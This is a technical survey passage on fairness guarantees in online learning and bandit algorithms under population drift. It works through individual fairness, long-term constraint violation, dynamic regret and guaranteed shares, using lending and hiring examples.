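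No version of the guarantee about future applicants can hold under arbitrary drift, because if the averaged policy is unfair to even one possible pair, an adversary can send that pair in every later round. A weaker guarantee is possible when drift is limited. For example, if the share of any set of pairs changes by at most 10 percentage points, the 3.2% can rise to at most 13.2%. More auditing of the old population reduces the 3.2% but not the increase from drift.

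Bechavod and colleagues, whose lender starts by approving everyone, use i.i.d. data to prove a different kind of guarantee, that false positive rates are nearly equal in every round. They also prove that their trade-off between regret and fairness is the best possible. Their proof uses two almost identical populations and two accurate rules, only one of which is fair. Until the learner can tell the populations apart, it can be sure of fairness only by approving everyone or rejecting everyone. Telling them apart takes about $1/\gamma^2$ rounds for a permitted gap of $\gamma$, or about 1,000 rounds for a gap of 3.2 points. Early applicants get equal treatment, but the lender makes more errors as a result. The auditor's method, by contrast, tolerates unfairness while it learns but doesn't need a fixed population.

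### Why this criterion survives when equalized odds does not

A violation of individual fairness involves two people in the same round, under the same policy. Later rounds can't create or cancel it, so the lender can add up violations just as it adds up errors, and the total is zero if every round is fair.

Equalized odds lacks this property, so in the earlier proof, rounds that were each fair could add up to a gap of 37.5 points. The auditor would not catch that gap because it is between people who applied before the switch and those who applied after. Individual fairness can still be guaranteed on adversarial data partly because it is a less demanding requirement.

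### What the auditor misses

The proofs hold even if the auditors change from round to round and contradict one another, but their disagreement weakens the benchmark. The lender is compared only with policies that would have satisfied every auditor in every round. If one auditor cares only about income and another only about repayment history, the only policies left may be those that give every applicant the same chance of approval. When 80% of applicants would repay, the best of these policies is wrong 20% of the time, so low regret does not guarantee an error rate below 20%.

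Panels can reduce this problem. Bechavod and Roth count a violation when a chosen share of the panel objects to the same pair. If three of five auditors must object, the panel's verdict on any pair matches that of the third-strictest auditor for that pair, so the proof for a single auditor still applies. *Monotone Individual Fairness* allows any voting rule under which an extra objection can't overturn a finding of unfairness, such as "auditor 3 objects, or at least four of the five do". Most such rules require auditors to list every pair they object to. If each auditor named only one, they might all name different pairs, and the panel would miss a pair that most of them consider unfair.

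The number of unfair rounds is also a poor measure of how many people are affected. A round with ten applicants has 45 pairs, and the count goes up by one whether the lender treats one pair unfairly or many. The bounds don't prevent violations from falling mostly on the earliest applicants, who arrive before the learner has had much feedback.

Another objection is that auditors judge probabilities and not decisions. A lender that tosses a coin to choose which of two identical applicants gets a loan treats them equally by this definition, but an auditor who saw only the final decisions would find every toss unfair. Auditing probabilities also takes the efficient methods a lot of computation, because they can't calculate the probabilities directly and have to estimate them by drawing rules at random. For two applicants per round, a tolerance of 0.2 and a million rounds, *Monotone Individual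 Fairness* needs about 32,000 draws in each round, while earlier methods needed up to a million.

In *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, Gupta and Kamble (2018) prove that extending the fairness comparison to people in different rounds makes linear regret unavoidable in all but trivial cases. In their example, a bank enters a new market knowing only its applicants' ages, and not whether older people default more or less often. The bank must lend every later 18-year-old the same amount it lent the first, even if that amount was a mistake.

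Gupta and Kamble propose a one-sided rule under which each applicant must do at least about as well as similar people did earlier. A bank can start with small loans for everyone and raise the amounts as it learns. It learns little from very small loans because hardly anyone defaults on them, but larger loans commit it to lending that much to bad risks as well. Gupta and Kamble show how to balance these two problems and achieve sublinear regret.

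Their result assumes a fixed population, and the one-sided rule works badly when the population drifts. A bank that raised its loans to \$10,000 during a boom can't reduce them for similar applicants in a recession. If the right amount is now \$2,000, the bank lends each of them \$8,000 too much, and its regret grows linearly for as long as the recession lasts.

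## Proofs about long-term constraints and tracking drift

A learner can follow a drifting population while keeping the total violation of a fairness constraint sublinear. How useful this guarantee is depends on how the lender writes the constraint and which rules the learner is compared with.

Suppose the lender now handles applicants in monthly batches. Each month it picks a rule $x_t$, and then learns the rule's loss $f_t(x_t)$ and its constraint value $g_t(x_t)$, which is at most zero if the rule kept within the limit. For demographic parity with a tolerance of $\epsilon$, the constraint could be

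$$g_t(x) = \bigl|\text{approval rate in A} - \text{approval rate in B}\bigr| - \epsilon .$$

There are several ways to add up these values. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, monthly gaps of 8 points and 1 point give values of 3 and −4. The plain sum is −1, because the second month's slack cancels the first month's violation. Hard violation, also called cumulative constraint violation, adds only the positive values, which gives 3. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) calls the plain sum the weaker measure for this reason.

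The lender can also replace the absolute-value constraint with two constraints, one for gaps that favor group A and one for gaps that favor group B. A 10-point gap favoring A in one month and a 10-point gap favoring B in the next then cancel completely. With the absolute value, the total violation over the same two months is 10 points.

### Why fairness on average is too strong a benchmark

The obvious benchmark is the best fixed policy that meets the constraint on average over the whole sequence. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, prove that no learner can match it in general. Their counterexample has two actions, which can stand for two lending rules, and two kinds of round:

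| | Loose round | Tight round |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable rule | earns 1, gap is 1 unit under the limit | earns 1, gap is 1 unit over the limit |
| Cautious rule | earns 0, gap is 1 unit under the limit | loses 1, gap is 1 unit under the limit |

The lender has to pick a rule before it knows what kind of round is coming. A two-phase version of the game shows the difficulty. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and the first 500 are tight. The second phase can go one of two ways:

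1. All of the last 500 rounds are loose. The profitable rule then meets the constraint on average and earns 1,000, so a learner can match it only by using it almost throughout phase one.
2. A fair coin decides each of the last 500 rounds. The best fixed policy now uses the profitable rule with probability 2/3 and earns about 417. A learner that used the profitable rule throughout phase one is 500 units over the limit. It can work this off only by using the cautious rule in every remaining round, and it ends up with about 250.

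The lender can't tell during phase one which of these will happen. Its best compromise is to use the profitable rule in 8/9 of the first 500 rounds, which leaves it about 111 short in both cases. This shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so regret is linear. If the rounds were i.i.d., the lender could estimate the share of tight rounds early on and choose the right mixture.

The proof by Mannor and colleagues uses an adaptive adversary and doesn't need a fixed end date. The adversary sends tight rounds until the learner's use of the profitable rule has fallen to 75%, then sends an equal number of loose rounds, and repeats. At the end of each cycle the learner has earned at most 7/8 per round, while always using the profitable rule would have earned 1 and met the constraint. Mannor and colleagues also work out the most a learner can guarantee, which in this game is $1-q$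 per round, where $q$ is the share of tight rounds. With half the rounds tight, that is 0.5, compared with 1 for the best fixed policy.

### Competing with rules that are fair in every round

Most later work uses an easier benchmark, the best fixed policy that meets the constraint in every round. In the game above, such a policy can use the profitable rule at most half the time. If the second phase is all loose, it earns at most 250, a quarter of what the original benchmark earns.

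Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious regret minimization*, propose a compromise benchmark that must meet the constraint over every window of K rounds. This helps when bad and good rounds alternate quickly. It makes no difference in the example unless K is above 500, because the first 500 rounds are all tight.

Against the every-round benchmark, regret and hard violation can both be about $\sqrt T$. Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, achieve this at every time t, without knowing in advance when the sequence will end:

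1. The learner treats negative constraint values as zero, so good rounds can't offset bad ones.
2. It keeps a running total Q of past violations, slightly inflated.
3. After each round it takes a gradient step on the combined cost $f_t(x) + \lambda_t e^{\lambda_t Q}\max(g_t(x),0)$, where $\lambda_t$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt t$.

The benchmark policy never violates the constraint, so it incurs no penalty. Low regret on the combined cost therefore bounds the sum of the learner's real regret and a term of about $e^{\lambda_t Q}$. By breaking the constraint, the learner can beat the benchmark by at most an amount proportional to $t$, so $e^{\lambda_t Q}$ can't be much larger than $t$, and $Q$ can't be much larger than $\sqrt t \log t$.

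The logarithmic factors in the proof's explicit bound on violations are so large that the bound exceeds the worst possible total until about 4 million rounds.

Other work has slowed the growth of violations. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, lists a method from the same year whose regret and hard violation are both of order $\sqrt T$, with no logarithmic factor, when the number of adjustable parameters is fixed. *Breaking the $O(\sqrt{T})$ Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving $O(\sqrt{T})$ Static Regret* (2026) gives a method whose violations grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$.

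All of these results assume that at least one fixed policy meets the constraint in every round. Under drift, there may be no such policy. Suppose the lender adds a fixed number of points to group B's credit scores, and each point above or below the right adjustment opens a gap of one percentage point. The right adjustment is 25 points in the first year and 45 in the second. If the constraint allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points, the lender can use any adjustment from 20 to 30 in the first year and from 40 to 50 in the second. No single adjustment works in both years, so the benchmark contains no policies and the theorems don't apply. Yet a lender that switched from 25 to 45 at the start of the second year would meet the constraint throughout.

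For demographic parity, the lender can always keep the benchmark from being empty by including the policy "approve everyone", which has no gap in approval rates between groups in any population. But if that is the only policy in the benchmark, low regret means only that the learner does about as well as approving everyone.

### Tracking a benchmark that moves

Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025), in *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints*, let the benchmark switch rules $\Delta$ times. Each rule has to meet the constraint only during the stretch of rounds when the benchmark uses it. In the example above, the benchmark would use 25 in the first year and 45 in the second.

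Their method separates forecasting from deciding. For a lender with a finite list of rules, it could work like this:

1. Before each batch, a forecaster predicts every rule's accuracy and its approval rates in both groups.
2. The lender discards the rules that are predicted to break a constraint, and uses the most accurate of the rest according to the forecast.
3. The lender sees how every rule would have done, and the forecaster updates.

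Within every interval of consecutive rounds, the forecasts must be nearly unbiased both over the rounds in which the lender picks a given rule and over the rounds in which the forecaster predicts that a given rule will break a given constraint. They don't have to be accurate in every round. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* gives an algorithm that, with high probability, produces such forecasts on any sequence.

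The first condition limits violations. The lender picks only rules that are predicted to meet the constraints, and the forecasts for those rules are right on average, so the true constraint values can't add up to much more than zero. This argument needs the constraints to be linear in the quantities being forecast, so the lender has to use the two signed constraints. As a result, violations in opposite directions can cancel within an interval.

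The second condition keeps the lender from discarding good rules too often. Suppose a rule is always at least $\lambda$ under the limit, and the forecaster wrongly predicts $m$ times that it will exceed the limit. Each of those forecasts is off by more than $\lambda$ in the same direction, so together they are off by more than $\lambda m$. Near-unbiasedness limits this total to about $\sqrt m$, so $m$ can be at most about $1/\lambda^2$. The full bound on $m$ adds a term of order $n^{1/4}/\lambda$ for an interval of $n$ rounds. With a margin of $\lambda = n^{-1/4}$, both terms equal $\sqrt n$.

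The table gives the rates for regret and violations, omitting logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of rules and constraints. The violation rates for the whole sequence come from adding up the rates for the stretches between changes.

| | Interval of n rounds | Whole sequence | With T = 1,000,000 and Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rules have a margin of $n^{-1/4}$ | $\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt{T\Delta}$ | 3,200 |
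| Benchmark rules have no margin | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}\Delta$ | 100,000 |

Without a margin, the lender must tolerate a predicted violation of up to $T^{-1/3}$ in each round to avoid discarding rules that are exactly at the limit. This tolerance weakens the bound, which also doesn't improve for shorter intervals.

The margin is a serious restriction for fairness constraints, because even a rule with no gap is only $\epsilon$ under the limit. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, $n^{-1/4}$ doesn't fall to 0.05 until an interval has 160,000 rounds, so no rule qualifies in shorter intervals. The lender can instead use the same theorem with a fixed margin of 0.05, but then the bound on wrongly discarding a rule is about $400 + 20n^{1/4}$ rounds. A lender with 120 monthly batches gets no useful guarantee from that bound.

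*Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, has the lender permanently drop a rule the first time it breaks a constraint. Each rule can then cause at most one violation, so a lender with ten rules has at most ten, however long the sequence, and regret is still of order $\sqrt T$. This works badly under drift, because a rule that failed once in a recession can never be used again. The lender can keep separate lists of rules for different intervals, but the bound on violations is then proportional to the number of intervals, which is about 50 million for 10,000 rounds. The newer method's bounds grow only with the logarithm of that number, which makes tracking possible.

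Both methods need full-information feedback, which a lender that sees outcomes only for approved applicants doesn't have. Bandit feedback makes the problem harder still.

### Earlier algorithms for changing environments

The first theorems on fairness constraints in changing environments came from research on meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks, in this case batches of people. FairSAOML, a 2022 algorithm by Zhao and colleagues, runs several learners that restart at different intervals (every 1, 2, 4, 8 batches and so on) and gives more weight to those that have done well. If the population changes, the learners that restarted recently don't use old data.

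For every interval of $\tau$ batches, the theorem bounds regret by order $\sqrt{\tau \log T}$ and violations by order $(\tau T\log T)^{1/4}$. If T = 10,000 and we ignore constants, the bounds over 100 batches are about 30 for regret and 55 for violations. The violation bound averages 0.55 per batch, which is a very weak limit on a gap in approval rates, since that gap can't exceed 1. Over all 10,000 batches, the bound on violations is about 174, or 0.017 per batch.

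The analysis assumes that the loss and fairness functions are strongly convex and that the set of fair models stays the same, although which of them is most accurate can change. The theorem therefore does not cover the kind of drift in the credit score example.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fair Disentangled Online Learning for Changing Environments*, divide the model into a part that adapts to the environment and a final classifier that should stay the same. Their algorithm, FairDolce, has dynamic regret of order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$, where $P_T$ is the path length of the benchmark, and hard violation of order $\sqrt T$. These bounds also require convexity, which neural networks lack. The fairness function has no absolute value, and the violation includes only its positive part, so a gap in favor of the other group adds nothing to the total.

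Zhao (2024) extends FairSAOML with alternative sets of intervals. One set starts a new learner at every step, so it has 10,000 learners after 10,000 batches. Another has only 14 at that point and, unlike the original, doesn't require T to be known in advance.

### One person per round

Much of online learning theory assumes that one person arrives per round, which doesn't suit demographic parity well. Zhao and colleagues calculate the gap between groups in a batch by weighting each person in group A by $1/p$ and each person in group B by $-1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is group A's share of the batch. The average of the weighted approval probabilities is then group A's approval rate minus group B's.

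In a batch of one, p is either 0 or 1, and the formula divides by zero. The lender could use the long-run share instead, say 1/2. If h is the applicant's probability of approval, the constraint becomes

$$g_t = |\pm 2h| - \epsilon = 2h - \epsilon ,$$

whichever group the applicant belongs to. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the lender breaks the constraint whenever it gives anyone more than a 2.5% chance of approval. "Approve everyone" treats the groups identically but has a violation of 1.95 in every round.

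The two signed constraints solve half of the problem. On group A's rounds, the constraint against favoring A has the value $2h-\epsilon$, and on group B's rounds it has the value $-2h-\epsilon$. If each group makes up half the applicants, the sum over T rounds is

$$T\,\bigl(\text{approval rate in A} - \text{approval rate in B} - \epsilon\bigr),$$

which is exactly the long-run violation of parity. But a benchmark policy has to meet both constraints in every round. One of them limits h to 2.5% whenever a member of group A arrives, and the other does the same for group B. If 80% of applicants would repay, the best policy in the benchmark is wrong about at least 78% of them, while approving everyone is wrong about 20%. A learner could meet the guarantee by turning away nearly everybody.

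Batches solve the other half, provided that they are large enough. "Approve everyone" has no gap in any batch that includes both groups. A rule that approves 40% of each group on average has a gap only because of chance:

| People per group in each batch | Typical gap in percentage points | Share of batches with a gap above 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 2% |
| 3,000 | 1.3 | 0.008% |

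With 3,000 people per group, the rule has a 99% chance of staying within the limit for 120 months in a row, which would keep it in the benchmark. With 100 per group, it will almost certainly exceed the limit within a year and be excluded.

For small batches, a variant in *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* helps by comparing the learner with rules that meet the constraints in expectation in every round. A rule can then stay in the benchmark even if it violates a constraint on some batch by chance. With the two signed constraints, the 40% rule qualifies at any batch size, but the learner's violations can grow like $\sqrt T$ instead of staying below a fixed number.

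### How these results fit with the impossibility proofs

These theorems allow low regret and low violation on any sequence, while Blum and colleagues prove that a group-unaware learner can't combine low regret with equalized odds. These results don't contradict each other, whether the lender writes the constraint for individuals or for batches.

In the 8,000-applicant sequence that defeats group-unaware learners, good borrowers from group A and good borrowers from group B each make up a quarter of all applicants. For the violations to add up to the difference in false negative rates, an individual constraint has to multiply each good borrower's chance of rejection by 4. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a benchmark policy can then reject a good borrower with a probability of at most 1.25%. The scorecard rejects about 25% of them and the other expert rejects all of them, so the benchmark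 is empty. If the lender adds "approve everyone", the benchmark has one member, but that policy misclassifies half of all applicants, while the scorecard misclassifies a quarter. Unlike the constrained theorem, the impossibility proof requires low regret compared with the scorecard.

If the lender uses large batches instead, both experts meet the constraint every month, apart from chance variation, and are in the benchmark. A learner can have low regret relative to both and treat the two groups alike in every batch. The monthly violations then add up to zero, but the gap of 37.5 points over the whole history remains. The constraint also doesn't restrict the tracking learner in Theorem 5, because the two groups arrive in different periods and no batch contains both.

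### Whether opposite violations may cancel

If a lender favors group A by 10 percentage points for five years and group B by 10 points for the next five, the signed gaps sum to zero. This still seems unfair, because the people whom the lender wrongly rejected in the first five years gain nothing when it later approves other members of their group.

Aggarwal distinguishes three measures of violation. Terminal violation is the total over all rounds, or zero if that total is negative. Budget violation is the largest total over any interval of consecutive rounds, and hard violation adds up the violations in bad rounds only. In the ten-year example, ignoring the tolerance and using monthly batches, suppose the bias toward A comes first and the bias toward B second. The constraint against favoring A then has a terminal violation of zero, but its budget and hard violations are both 600 points. If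 the bias instead changes direction every month, the budget violation falls to 10 points and the other two are unchanged.

Budget violation is a sensible compromise when the gaps are mostly due to chance. It lets fluctuations that quickly reverse cancel out, but a lender can't use good years to offset later bad ones. The interval guarantee of Bechavod, Lu and Roth offers similar protection where its assumptions hold. Ignoring constants, it allows an average violation of about 10 percentage points over 100 rounds and 1 point over 10,000.

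When the lender knows the constraint values exactly, ruling out cancellation worsens the rates by at most a logarithmic factor. The effect is much larger when the values are noisy. For example, in monthly batches of 100 per group, the rule that approves 40% of each group exceeds the 5-point limit by an average of 1.9 points a month. Its hard violation therefore reaches about 230 points in ten years, even though the rule is fair.

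Aggarwal proves that a learner can't avoid this kind of problem, using two cases in which the learner sees the same data. In the first, the true limit is fixed but the learner's measurements are randomly too high or too low. In the second, the measurements are exact but the limit itself moves up and down by the same amount. A learner that stays well below the limit has high regret in the first case, and one that goes right up to the limit breaks the constraint about half the time in the second. The larger of regret and hard violation is therefore at least $\sigma T/6$ in the worst case, where $\sigma \le 1$ is the size of the noise and $T$ is the number of rounds. With noise of 0.07 and 10,000 rounds, that is about 117.

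Aggarwal's algorithm keeps budget violation to order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ with regret of order $\sqrt T$, and no algorithm with that regret can reduce the violation by more than a constant factor. A lender with small, noisy batches can therefore guarantee that its gaps roughly balance over every interval, at least if some fixed policy meets the constraint throughout. To guarantee that few individual months will be unfair, it would need to either use larger batches or accept a policy much more cautious than necessary.

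## Proofs about bandits

Most of the methods so far need full-information feedback. A learner with bandit feedback observes only the result of the option it chose. Each option is called an arm, and choosing it is called pulling the arm. The learner has to keep pulling arms it has little data on, because it cannot otherwise find out whether they are better than the one it currently ranks highest. This is called exploration, and here it means trying an option on real people.

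Fairness guarantees for bandits can hold under arbitrary drift if they concern only how often the learner pulls each arm, but they fail if they require the learner to know which arm is currently better.

### Never favoring a worse arm

Suppose the lender sorts applicants into k categories and has one loan to give in each round. Each category is an arm, and the reward is 1 if the borrower repays. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, call a learner fair if it never favors a worse arm over a better one, even while it is still learning. Let $\pi_i^t$ be the probability that the learner pulls arm i in round t, and $\mu_i$ the arm's mean reward. The learner is $\delta$-fair if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds in every round and for every pair of arms:

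$$\pi_i^t > \pi_j^t \quad\text{only if}\quad \mu_i > \mu_j .$$

A lender that knew the best category and always chose it would satisfy this condition. Finding that category is hard because the lender is not allowed to favor one before it has enough evidence.

Joseph and colleagues' algorithm, FairBandits, keeps a confidence interval for each arm's mean reward. Suppose that the intervals for four categories are as follows:

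| Category | Estimated range of the repayment rate |
|---|---|
| A | 74% to 86% |
| B | 66% to 78% |
| C | 58% to 70% |
| D | 40% to 52% |

A and B might be equally good, so the lender has to give them the same probability, and the same goes for B and C. It therefore has to treat A and C equally too, even though it can be confident that A is better. The three intervals form a chain, and the algorithm picks at random from the whole chain that contains the top arm. It can ignore D, which is worse than everything in the chain.

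If the means are fixed, the regret of FairBandits is of order

$$\sqrt{k^3\,T\,\ln(Tk/\delta)} .$$

The factor $k^3$ comes from the chain. After $t$ rounds, each of $k$ equally treated arms has been pulled about $t/k$ times, so its interval is about $\sqrt{k/t}$ wide. A chain of $k$ such intervals can span $k\sqrt{k/t}$, and the learner may be pulling arms that much worse than the best one. The bound is therefore uninformative until about $k^3$ rounds have passed, compared with about $k$ rounds for a learner without the fairness requirement. With 100 arms, that is a million rounds instead of 100.

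No fair algorithm can avoid this delay. In the proof, the possible means are evenly spaced from 1/3 to 2/3 in steps of $1/(3k)$, and each arm's mean is equally likely to be either of two neighboring values. Any two neighboring arms then have a 1/4 chance of having exactly equal means. It takes about $k^2$ pulls to tell which of the two values an arm has. Until then, the learner has to treat all $k$ arms alike, which takes about $k^3$ rounds. With many arms, it loses about 1/6 per round during this period, because the average arm has a mean of about 1/2 and the best arm has a mean of about 2/3.

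Joseph and colleagues also study a version with individual applicants, which does allow some drift. In each round, one applicant from each group arrives, and the lender chooses one. An adversary may choose the applications, so the mix of applicants can change in any way, but within each group, the relation between an application and the chance of repayment has to stay fixed.

The method uses a KWIK ("knows what it knows") learner. For each applicant, the learner either estimates the chance of repayment to within a small error or outputs "I don't know", which it may do only a limited number of times on any sequence. If it outputs "I don't know" for at least one applicant, the lender chooses among all the applicants at random. Otherwise, the lender chains the estimates as before.

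How long this takes depends on the relation the lender has to learn. If the chance of repayment is a linear function of d features, the number of rounds needed is polynomial in d. But people might instead repay exactly when they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default. Any fair learner then needs a number of rounds exponential in d, although the same problem is easy without the fairness requirement.

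Newer work on this kind of fairness achieves much better rates under stronger assumptions. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, require the ordering to be right for every possible applicant, including kinds that have yet to apply. For linear rewards, they show that fairness raises the best possible regret from order $\log T$ to order $\log^2 T$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret rises from about 14 to 191. They assume that applicants are i.i.d. and that each arm is clearly the best for a fixed share of them, and a change in who applies could break both assumptions.

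### When the rewards change

If rewards can change arbitrarily from one round to the next, a learner that may favor an arm only when it is better has to treat all arms equally forever. Suppose a lender has seen 80% of borrowers in category A and 40% in category B repay over 10,000 rounds. In the next round, the true repayment rates may still be 80% and 40%, or both may have moved to 60%. The history is the same in either case, so the lender's probabilities of choosing A and B are the same too. If it favors A, it is unfair in the second case.

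A $\delta$-fair lender can therefore depart from equal treatment in any given round with probability at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and rates that in fact stay at 80% and 40%, it loses at least 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 repayments per round compared with always choosing A, or at least 1,900 over 10,000 rounds. The loss grows linearly with the number of rounds. Full-information feedback wouldn't help, because the lender would still see only past rewards.

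Slow drift leaves some room. A.R and Dukkipati (2020), in *A Regret Bound for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints*, assume that no arm's mean reward moves by more than $T^{-\kappa}$ per round and that the learner knows $\kappa$. Their algorithm, Fair-UCBe, adapts FairBandits as follows:

1. It estimates each arm's reward from only the latest $t^\alpha/k$ pulls of that arm.
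2. It widens the confidence intervals to allow for drift since those pulls.
3. With probability $T^{-\alpha/2}$, it chooses at random among all k arms, including those outside the chain.

The forced exploration in step 3 is fair because it gives every arm the same extra chance of being pulled. A simulation with two arms and a million rounds shows why the algorithm needs it. The first arm's mean starts at 0.95 and falls by one millionth per round, while the second arm's starts at 0.05 and rises at the same rate, so they cross after 450,000 rounds. Fair-UCBe tracked both arms, but FairBandits soon stopped pulling the second arm and could no longer track its reward. When the arms cross, the running average for the first arm is still about 0.73, so the learner has no reason to try the second.

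The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much history the learner uses. A neglected arm gets a pull about once every $kT^{\alpha/2}$ rounds, so its latest $T^\alpha/k$ pulls can go back about $T^{3\alpha/2}$ rounds, and its mean can have moved by $T^{3\alpha/2-\kappa}$ since then. The error from chance is of order $T^{-\alpha/2}$ for a fixed number of arms. Drift is the smaller of the two errors only if $\alpha$ is below $\kappa/2$, which is the condition in the theorem when T is large. The regret is then of order

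$$k^{3/2}\,T^{1-\alpha/2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. This is dynamic regret, measured against the best arm in each round. It grows with T at almost the same rate as the bound for a similar algorithm without the fairness requirement.

The bound is sublinear, but it can take a very long time to become useful. It falls below T, the most that a learner could possibly lose, only when T exceeds $k^{3/\alpha}$. With five arms, and ignoring constants and logarithms:

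| $\kappa$ | Most an arm's mean can move in total | Limit on $\alpha$ | Rounds before the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $\sqrt T$ | 0.25 | $5^{12}$, about 244 million |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | $5^{6}$, about 15,600 |
| 2 | $1/T$ | 1 | $5^{3}$ = 125 |

A lender that makes 10,000 decisions a day would need about 67 years to reach 244 million rounds. This figure leaves out a correction to the limit on $\alpha$ that disappears only slowly as $T$ grows. With the correction, the lender needs more than 100 billion rounds. When the regret bound first becomes informative, the fairness guarantee can still fail with a probability of up to $2T^{-\alpha/2}$, which is 18% for five arms.

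The case $\kappa = 1$ is more practical. The bound becomes informative after about 15,600 rounds, but an arm can switch from never giving a reward to always giving one at most once in the sequence.

Even when the true rewards never change, a small disturbance in what the learner observes can cause lasting unfairness. Zhang and Wang study an attacker who alters the observed rewards, for example a seller who buys fake clicks. Suppose two arms are equally good for some kinds of applicant. By altering a few early observations for those applicants, the attacker can make the learner drop one arm and favor the other from then on. The total alteration needs to grow only polylogarithmically with T, but the number of unfair decisions grows linearly.

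Regret keeps its usual order because the arms that the learner confuses are equally good. A lender that monitored only its profits would therefore not detect the confusion.

Zhang and Wang's robust algorithm explores for longer and requires a larger estimated difference before it favors an arm. For linear rewards, its regret is of order $\log^2 T + C$, where C is the total alteration, and no fair algorithm can do better. The learner has to know C in advance. The result also doesn't cover real drift, because merit is defined by the true rewards, which stay fixed.

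### Guaranteed shares

A guaranteed minimum share for each arm is much easier to maintain, because it does not depend on merit. In *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2020) give each arm i a share $r_i$ below $1/k$. After every round t, the learner must have pulled the arm at least $r_i t$ times, rounded down. Their example is a platform that learns it earns more by showing a housing advertisement to men. A guaranteed share of 40% for women would prevent it from showing the advertisement almost only to men.

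If any arm has fallen behind its share, the learner pulls the one furthest behind. Otherwise, it lets an ordinary bandit algorithm choose.

The proof uses only pull counts, so the guaranteed shares hold for any rewards, even those chosen by an adaptive adversary. In each round that an arm isn't pulled, it falls less than $1/k$ of a pull further behind its guaranteed share. With five arms, an arm can go five rounds without being pulled and fall less than one pull further behind, and in five rounds the learner can pull every arm once.

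The regret bounds assume fixed reward distributions. They compare the learner with the best policy that respects the shares, and the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$. It can be far lower. Suppose there are five arms with a share of 10% each, and the best arm's mean reward is 0.2 higher than that of the other four. The shares reduce the expected reward by 4 × 10% × 0.2 = 0.08 per round, but the benchmark policy has the same loss. After about 20,000 rounds, the bound on total regret beyond this loss is only about 3.4, because by then the guaranteed pulls provide all the exploration needed by UCB1, the standard algorithm in this analysis.

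Under drift, this form of guarantee has a weakness, because the learner can count early pulls toward later rounds. If an arm guaranteed 10% of pulls gets half of the first 1,000, those 500 pulls satisfy the guarantee until round 5,000. A group that did well in a boom could therefore go without a loan for the next 4,000 rounds, and the lender would still meet the guarantee.

*Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Modi and colleagues, 2019) closes this gap by requiring the learner to choose each arm with probability at least v in every round. The learner also sees a context before it chooses, such as the type of job it is about to assign to a worker. The losses may be adversarial, even adaptively so, but the contexts must be i.i.d. draws from a distribution that the learner knows.

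Since the learner sees only the loss of the arm it chose, it divides that loss by the probability of choosing the arm. This makes the loss estimates correct on average for all arms. In each round, it then picks the probabilities that minimize the estimated past loss plus a term that keeps them from becoming too extreme, subject to the minimum shares. With M contexts and K arms, the proof gives regret of at most

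$$\tfrac{3}{2}\sqrt{TMK\ln K}$$

compared with the best fixed probabilities that respect the shares. For two types of job, five workers and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 600. This is essentially the rate for the same problem without guaranteed shares. Adversarial losses do no harm here because the set of permitted probabilities is fixed and known, whereas under merit-based fairness it changes with the rewards.

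Drift in the contexts can break the guarantee, because the minimum applies to the average over contexts. Suppose the two types of job are equally common. The system can give a worker a 10% share by assigning them 20% of the second type and none of the first. If the second type then falls to a tenth of all jobs, the worker's share drops to 2%.

A drifting population can also change which fair policy is best. No matter who applies, the learner in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* can respect the limit on how fast decisions change with people's features, but the regret bounds require i.i.d. applicants. Suppose loans are profitable above a credit score of 600, and the fairness limit means the approval probability must take at least 100 points to rise from 0 to 1. If most applicants near 600 are slightly above it, the rise should start near 500, so that nearly all of them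 get a loan. If most are slightly below, it should start near 600. Even a lender that knew exactly how scores relate to repayment would have to relearn its policy when different people started to apply.

### Welfare shared among several people

Sometimes one decision affects several people, as when a town chooses one of K bus timetables each day for N neighborhoods. Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, measure fairness by Nash social welfare, the geometric mean of people's expected benefits. Benefits of 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for benefits of 0.5 and 0.5. The best policy may mix several arms at random so that nobody does too badly.

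On i.i.d. data with bandit feedback, the regret of their algorithm is of order $K^{2/N}\,T^{(N-1)/N}$, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve the exponent of $T$. The rate is $\sqrt T$ with two people and gets worse as the number of people, $N$, grows. For a million rounds, $T^{(N-1)/N}$ is 1,000 with two people, about 32,000 with four and about 251,000 with ten.

Learning is slow because the geometric mean is very sensitive to small benefits. Suppose that nine out of ten neighborhoods are happy with all five timetables. The tenth gets nothing from four of them and an expected benefit of 5 in a million from the fifth. The fifth timetable then has a welfare of about 0.30, and the others have a welfare of zero. The town can't reliably find the fifth timetable within a million rounds, so the best it can do is choose at random, which gives a welfare of about 0.25. It loses about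 0.044 per round, or 44,000 over the million rounds. Earlier work used the product of the benefits instead. The product is less sensitive near zero than the geometric mean and allows regret of order $\sqrt T$ on i.i.d. data.

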